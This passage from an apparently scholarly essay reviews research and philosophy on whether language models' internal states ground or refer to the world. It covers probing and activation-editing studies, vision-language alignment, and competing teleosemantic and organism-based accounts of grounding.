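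*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data and describes curved structures for release dates and American places in Llama-2. If the maps are curved, that may also help explain why linear probes fail on an unseen continent, since a straight line that fits one part of a curve can miss the rest. Longitude poses a special problem because 179° east and 179° west are close together on Earth but far apart as numbers (179 and −179). *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines whether models capture this wraparound.

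### Moving a city inside a model

Several researchers have edited the location or date that a model encodes, much as others edited the board state encoded by a model trained on Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2 that tracked the release dates of artworks. Fixing its activation at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

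In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, a small text-only model, prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of". They adjusted the activations in a middle layer so that a probe put the city closer to its true location or further away. Moving cities closer raised the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving them further away reduced it to almost zero.

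*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this experiment as an example of making a model's internal structure match the world more or less closely. The large drop is limited evidence, because 80 rounds of pushing activations in the wrong direction might simply damage them. Stronger evidence would be that moving a city's represented location also changed its country to match. Chen and colleagues tested this with a classifier that identified a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

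Later work achieved more precise control in a simpler setting. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the encoded positions of objects and asked the model where an object was. The model's answer matched the new position in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 for "right", but in only 5 for "behind". This is good evidence that the model used the encoded positions for most of these directions. But these were positions of objects relative to one another, and no similar result shows that a model can relocate a city and get everything else about it right.

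### Comparing language models with vision models

Researchers can also compare a language model with a model that learned from pictures, without choosing a structure such as CIELAB or a map. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. For each of thousands of concepts, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of the concept, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 percent of the concepts to find the rotation that best mapped one set of vectors onto the other, and tested it on the rest.

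With the best pairs of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest to the rotated picture vector, out of 79,059 candidates, about 64 percent of the time. The baselines, such as shuffling the vectors among the words, all scored below 1 percent. Larger language models matched the vision models better. Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model learned from independent sources, so whatever they have in common must come from the world.

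That argument works only for vision models that learned from pictures alone. The best matches came from ResNet models, which learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and named. The worst came from MAE models, which learned only to fill in missing parts of pictures. So some of the similarity may come from human categories rather than directly from the world. Li and colleagues reported results for the vision model CLIP separately because it had learned from pictures together with their captions. But even the MAE models did far better than the baselines, so human categories can't explain the whole result.

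In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that pictures, text and other data are all projections of the same underlying reality, and that models converge on a shared representation of it as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model's representations and the caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model's, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.

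Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more data. With 1,024 pairs, 13.5 percent of the neighbors agreed, compared with about 1 percent by chance. With 15 million pairs, only 0.8 percent did, which is still far above chance but far from showing a shared representation. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbor in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that the two kinds of model have similar broad categories but organize the details differently. Neighbors from two vision models, or from two language models, continued to agree in the larger collections.

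This fits Li and colleagues' results better than one might expect. They say that a word's 100 nearest neighbors roughly correspond to a broad class of meaning. When they looked for a match among only the ten nearest, they found one for at most about a fifth of the concepts.

Recent papers disagree about whether better models will close the gap between vision and language. Koepke and colleagues found that the gains from stronger language models level off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the gains continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but agreement between vision and language still falls well short of agreement between models of the same kind. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can fully align the two because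 of the data themselves, so larger models won't fix the problem. The strong version of the hypothesis therefore looks doubtful, although these results all allow for a good deal of shared structure.

The details matter most for matching words to pictures without labeled examples, as the statistician octopus would have to do. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for translating one model's vectors into another's without paired data. In one test, it found the right text among 8,192 candidates 99 percent of the time. But both models had been trained on text, so the method had matched only words with words. According to Koepke and colleagues, attempts to match pictures with words in this way have worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of about 100 categories. Agreement about broad categories might let the octopus tell words for trees from words for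 vehicles, but it would probably not be enough to tell "elm" from "beech".

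## When an internal state is about something in the world

A probe can read a city's rough position off a language model's activations, so the activations carry information about where the city is. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense, because fires cause it, but smoke doesn't represent fire. One sign of the difference is that a belief or a map can be wrong about its subject, while smoke can't. If smoke comes from a machine at a concert and someone shouts "Fire!", the mistake is that person's.

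Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a model's internal states about something, as beliefs and maps are, rather than just correlated with it, as smoke is with fire. Their vector grounding problem is Harnad's symbol grounding problem restated for systems that compute with vectors. The problem is whether such a system's states and outputs can be about things outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. They think this is possible, even for models that learned from text alone, but they don't think it implies that models understand anything. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without knowing what edges are.

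### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or from movement | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
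| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of a word | Two people checking that they mean the same by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding can solve the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which helps only if the second is already about something. Linking "dog" to a mental image, for example, doesn't explain what makes the image an image of dogs. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

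The elimination alone does not rule out sensorimotor grounding. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper also counts direct contact between a system's sensors and the world as sensorimotor grounding. Such contact does connect representations to something outside them, so a separate argument has to show that reference doesn't require it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that most people can talk about enriched uranium despite never having been near it. Referential grounding is only their name for whatever connects a representation to its object, so choosing it mostly states the problem. They answer it with two conditions on internal states.

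### Information and selection

The information condition requires a state to carry information about a thing because the two are causally connected, though the connection may be long and indirect. The system must also use the state because it carries that information. The editing experiments on game models are relevant to this second requirement because they show that a model's predictions depend on the encoded board.

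The selection condition requires that some process, such as evolution or learning, kept the state because carrying the information was useful. This gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform. Theories that explain content in this way are called teleosemantic. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) uses the standard example of a frog. When a fly passes, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells reliably fired at flies ate and had offspring, while those whose cells fired at shadows went hungry. The cells therefore have the function of detecting flies, and when they fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly.

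Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model can meet the information condition because the world shapes what people write. Even the form of a sentence can reflect what it describes, as when the three verbs of "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. The model gets this information only through other people's writing, but so does a person who reads about uranium. In a 2026 post about the paper, they concede that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on humans for information about the world.

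The selection condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards only matching text, so it isn't obvious how it could give any internal state the function of tracking cities or trees.

### Does fine-tuning select for truth?

Their main argument is based on fine-tuning. The people who rate a model's answers usually consider truthfulness, so the rewards depend partly on how the world is.

Suppose a pretrained model has one internal state that links Australia's capital with Canberra, and another that links it with Sydney because many people make that mistake. If raters reward "Canberra", training will strengthen the first state and weaken the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the first state survives because it carries correct information about Australia, and that it thereby acquires the function of carrying that information. If the model later answers "Sydney", it misrepresents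 Australia.

But the raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would strengthen the other state. This differs from the frog's case in an important way, because a pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog, whereas a false answer that the raters like earns the full reward. Cojocariu makes much the same objection, that fine-tuning selects for text that satisfies the raters, who are themselves in touch with the world.

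A defender can reply that fine-tuning selects internal states by how well they do over many cases. If raters check thousands of answers about capitals against an atlas, a state that tracks the capitals will do better overall than one that tracks the raters' tastes. The best explanation of the state's success is then that it gets the capitals right. This reply seems good only where raters check the facts, rather than guessing or simply preferring a confident answer. So fine-tuning probably selects for truth in some areas and for approval in others, and the model may contain nothing that marks which areas are which.

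Rewards for passing an automatic check, such as getting a sum right, don't depend on anybody's opinion. But these rewards are most reliable in mathematics and programming, where reference to distant physical things matters least. For a question about elms, an automatic check usually compares the answer with another piece of text.

Raters can't ask about every village, so fine-tuning may never have tested a model's state for a particular one. That isn't a serious problem if training selects a general way of encoding places, just as a frog's detector has the function of detecting even flies that no frog has met before. But researchers would have to show, using probes, that a model encodes villages and capitals in the same way.

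### Whose function is it?

Even if fine-tuning selects for truth, the resulting function might belong to the developers and not to the model. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, compares a language model to a PID controller, a simple device that keeps a quantity such as temperature steady by correcting errors. Engineers tune the controller's settings until it works well by their own standards. Kryszak asks why, if fine-tuning gives content to a language model's states, this tuning shouldn't also give content to the controller's states.

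One answer is that a controller's internal reading does represent the temperature of a room. The reading can be wrong about the temperature, and it is reasonable to call this a very simple kind of representation if representation doesn't require a mind. The comparison then shows that even very simple systems can have content, which Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept more easily than someone who thinks that content implies understanding.

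Another answer is that a function can come from people without depending on their interpretation. Trainers reward a truffle dog for finding truffles they want to sell, but the state that guides the dog to a truffle is about truffles whether or not the trainer is watching. The dog could smell things before anyone trained it, while a language model had no such earlier contact with the world. This difference raises the question of whether such contact is necessary, but it doesn't show that a function must depend on its designer's interpretation.

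### Prediction without fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to make a model's internal states about something in the world. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it acquires because they help with prediction. In their main example, Othello-GPT, keeping track of the board reduces the model's errors, so training preserves states that do this, and those states acquire the function of tracking the board.

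Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer the objection that training selects only for predicting tokens by pointing out that evolution similarly selects only for leaving offspring, yet a frog's cells still have the function of detecting flies. A state's function depends on how it contributes to success, and the editing experiments show fairly well how Othello-GPT's internal states do so.

A better objection concerns what the states are about. The version of Othello-GPT with the most accurate internal board learned from computer-generated games, in which nobody put a disc on a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a game as having a small world of its own, whose pieces and positions aren't parts of language. On that view, the model's states can be about positions in the game. But they are still a poor precedent for states about Paris, which people can visit and which nobody could work out from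 a list of legal moves.

Ordinary text adds the problem of false beliefs. When a writer mistakenly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, pretraining rewards the model for predicting "Sydney". Encoding both the actual capital and the common mistake improves prediction, because well-informed writers will give one answer and careless writers the other. Pretraining may therefore preserve a state that tracks the capital and, for the same reason, a state that tracks the mistake. It provides no standard by which the output "Sydney" would be an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right to make their claim mainly about formally constrained domains such as games.

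Another proposal is that a prompt can create a temporary function. When Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few labelled grids, the examples set a standard by which its next answer could be right or wrong, although its weights stayed the same. It is less clear that the prompt selects anything, since GPT-3 gets no feedback on its answer and keeps nothing afterwards.

### Recordings, pictures and bodies

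The same draft uses a thought experiment to challenge the common view that a model with a camera or a body would avoid the problem. In it, surgeons fit millions of people at birth with a sensorigraph, an implant that records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of these recordings from what came before.

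The S-model would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, so it would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But it would never have kicked a ball itself and, like a language model, would only have learned to predict records of what other beings did. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding is distinct from referential grounding.

The example may help their case less than they think. They grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and the S-model looks like a strong candidate by their own selection condition. A state that tracks a falling cup helps predict whether there will be a crash, which depends on the cup and not on anyone's beliefs about it. If prediction can select states that track an Othello board, it should also be able to select states that track cups.

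The draft's treatment of CLIP raises a similar doubt. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but according to the draft, this gave it no function that depends on how the world is. Yet people wrote the captions to describe what was in the pictures, and they mostly did so accurately. If people's ratings of answers can give a text-only model such a function, it is hard to see why people's captions couldn't do the same for CLIP.

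Their argument about bodies is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states are no more about apples than they were before it was connected to the robot. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that another agent's states were about objects. This agent moved around a simulated room, read the names of unfamiliar objects, and got a reward for picking up the right one when told to fetch "a dax". Its success depended on the object, at least within the simulation.

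Robots have since moved closer to the second case. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from a combination of images, language, joint positions and records of the robot's actions. They think training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result. This avoids the worry about approval, since a cup that slips out of a robot's hand breaks even if every rater liked the plan. The worry still applies to the extent that a robot learns by imitating recorded movements, because its training then rewards it for matching the recording.

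They also ask what has the content when a model works with a memory, a search engine and other tools. It might be the model, one component of the system, or the whole process over time, and they leave this open.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad still argues that a system needs a body and the ability to act on things, as a robot can, before any of its words can connect to their referents. On this view, language models pass written tests by "cheating", because they draw on an enormous amount of text written by people who have that ability.

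Some evidence suggests that models lack something the senses provide. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. The models resembled people in features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not in those that do. This supports Harnad's view of what it takes to have a human concept of, say, a flower. It is much weaker evidence about reference, since a person who has never seen or smelled a flower can still ask for one.

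### Grounding as something organisms have

Cojocariu rejects the idea that training could give a model's states a connection to the world. He thinks the debate is wrong to start by asking how words connect to the things they name. A cat following a mouse is in contact with the mouse without any words. A child gets to know cats by meeting them, and later attaches the word "cat" to what she knows. For Cojocariu, grounding is this earlier contact between an organism and things that matter to it, and reference results when language is connected to that contact. A language model starts with language, and he holds that it can't acquire the contact from there.

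He thinks teleosemantics seemed plausible because its examples were animals such as frogs. A frog succeeds or fails in the world according to its own need to eat, which produces a state that helps it cope with the world. A language model instead learns from text, by standards taken from human raters, so the state it develops helps it produce more text.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop firing when it goes away. A model's state for "fire" has only the ancestry, since fires are among its distant causes but it doesn't respond to any fire. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting they step outside for some fresh air.

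The Mars example shows that the model would be dangerously out of date, not that its words fail to refer. The advice is terrible because "outside" applies to the place beyond the airlock, and an old guidebook from Earth could contain the same advice. Coupling also can't be a general requirement for reference, since nobody's word "Peano" responds to Peano any longer.

Cojocariu also compares a model with a photograph of a cat, which preserves the structure of the scene but, he says, doesn't refer to the cat. He then says models are more like an AI-generated picture of a cat that never existed. This second comparison is hard to reconcile with his concession that a causal chain runs from fires, through people's writing, to the model's state for "fire". A photograph is at least a picture of a particular cat because of how it was made, and defenders of derivative reference want to say something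 similar about a model's words.

Cojocariu's remaining argument is that a speaker needs some direct contact with the world before second-hand words can mean anything. Davidson required something similar. Luke's case doesn't refute this serious position, since Luke has met plenty of people and things. But Cojocariu mostly gets the requirement from his definition of grounding as something that organisms achieve through experience. He adds that no language-based test could distinguish real grounding from a good enough mastery of language. If he is right, neither a model's behavior nor a probe could count for or against his view.

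### Profiles instead of single links

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that people can pass on reference through language, but objects to picturing reference as a line from one word to one thing. "Paris" can bring to mind the capital of France, the Louvre, the attacks of 2015 or a childhood holiday, and different speakers make different connections. Rhee calls the whole organized pattern a referential profile. It includes ways of describing the city, telling it apart from Paris, Texas, correcting mistakes about it, and carrying on a conversation about it. We can't look into other people's minds, so we use their ability to do such things to judge whether they are referring to Paris.

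Rhee thinks models can have a derivative version of this. Training turns the patterns that people's use of "Paris" leaves in text into numerical patterns, and the surrounding words determine which of these become active. This account fits what researchers have found about ambiguous words and describes a model's competence better than a single link would.

The profile account is less successful at explaining what makes a word refer. If the profile determined the referent, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and the old objections to descriptivism would apply. Rhee offers profiles to supplement a word's causal history, not replace it, and read that way the two are compatible. The history connects "Paris" with two places, and the profile helps explain which of them a passage is about.

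### What a probe can show about reference

Luke's case also limits what a failed probe can show. If researchers could probe Luke's brain for Peano's place of birth, they would find nothing, but his word would still refer to Peano. Likewise, a model may encode a small town in the wrong province, or encode nothing about its location, and the town's name in its output may still refer to the town.

A successful probe, on the other hand, may not show that an internal state is about something in the world. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that learned from ant trails. Every probe would get the same score on it as on an identical model that learned from Wikipedia, and every edit would have the same effect on both. But if words need the right history to refer, only the Wikipedia model's "Tokyo" could refer to Tokyo. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, too, only that model's internal states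 could be about Tokyo, because Tokyo played no part in producing the ants' trails. If people who know Tokyo later fine-tuned the ant-trail model for accuracy, its states might begin to acquire a suitable history, as Davidson thought Swampman could in time.

A detailed inner model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference on any view that makes reference depend on history. Probes are relevant only if a theory of reference gives internal states a role. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, probing and editing can help show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but it also matters whether training preserved the state for that reason. Researchers can't establish this by probing the finished model alone, but they could investigate it by saving copies during training and checking whether the state grows stronger as it begins to reduce errors. For Stone and Stojnić,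 it matters whether a model distinguishes the two words spelled "racket", and probes can test that directly. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the relevant internal fact would be whatever allows a model to continue a word's history, and they don't say what that is.

What a state represents may also differ from what a word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that words get their meaning from more basic states, such as the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. In their 2026 post, they also suggest that a model's states may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. If a model's words had to take their meaning from such states, "elm" in its output might not mean *elm*. Putnam's case of elms and beeches suggests that the word could still mean *elm*. A model that doesn't distinguish the two trees internally may have a state about both, while its word "elm" refers only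 to elms if it inherits its referent from the people who wrote the training text.
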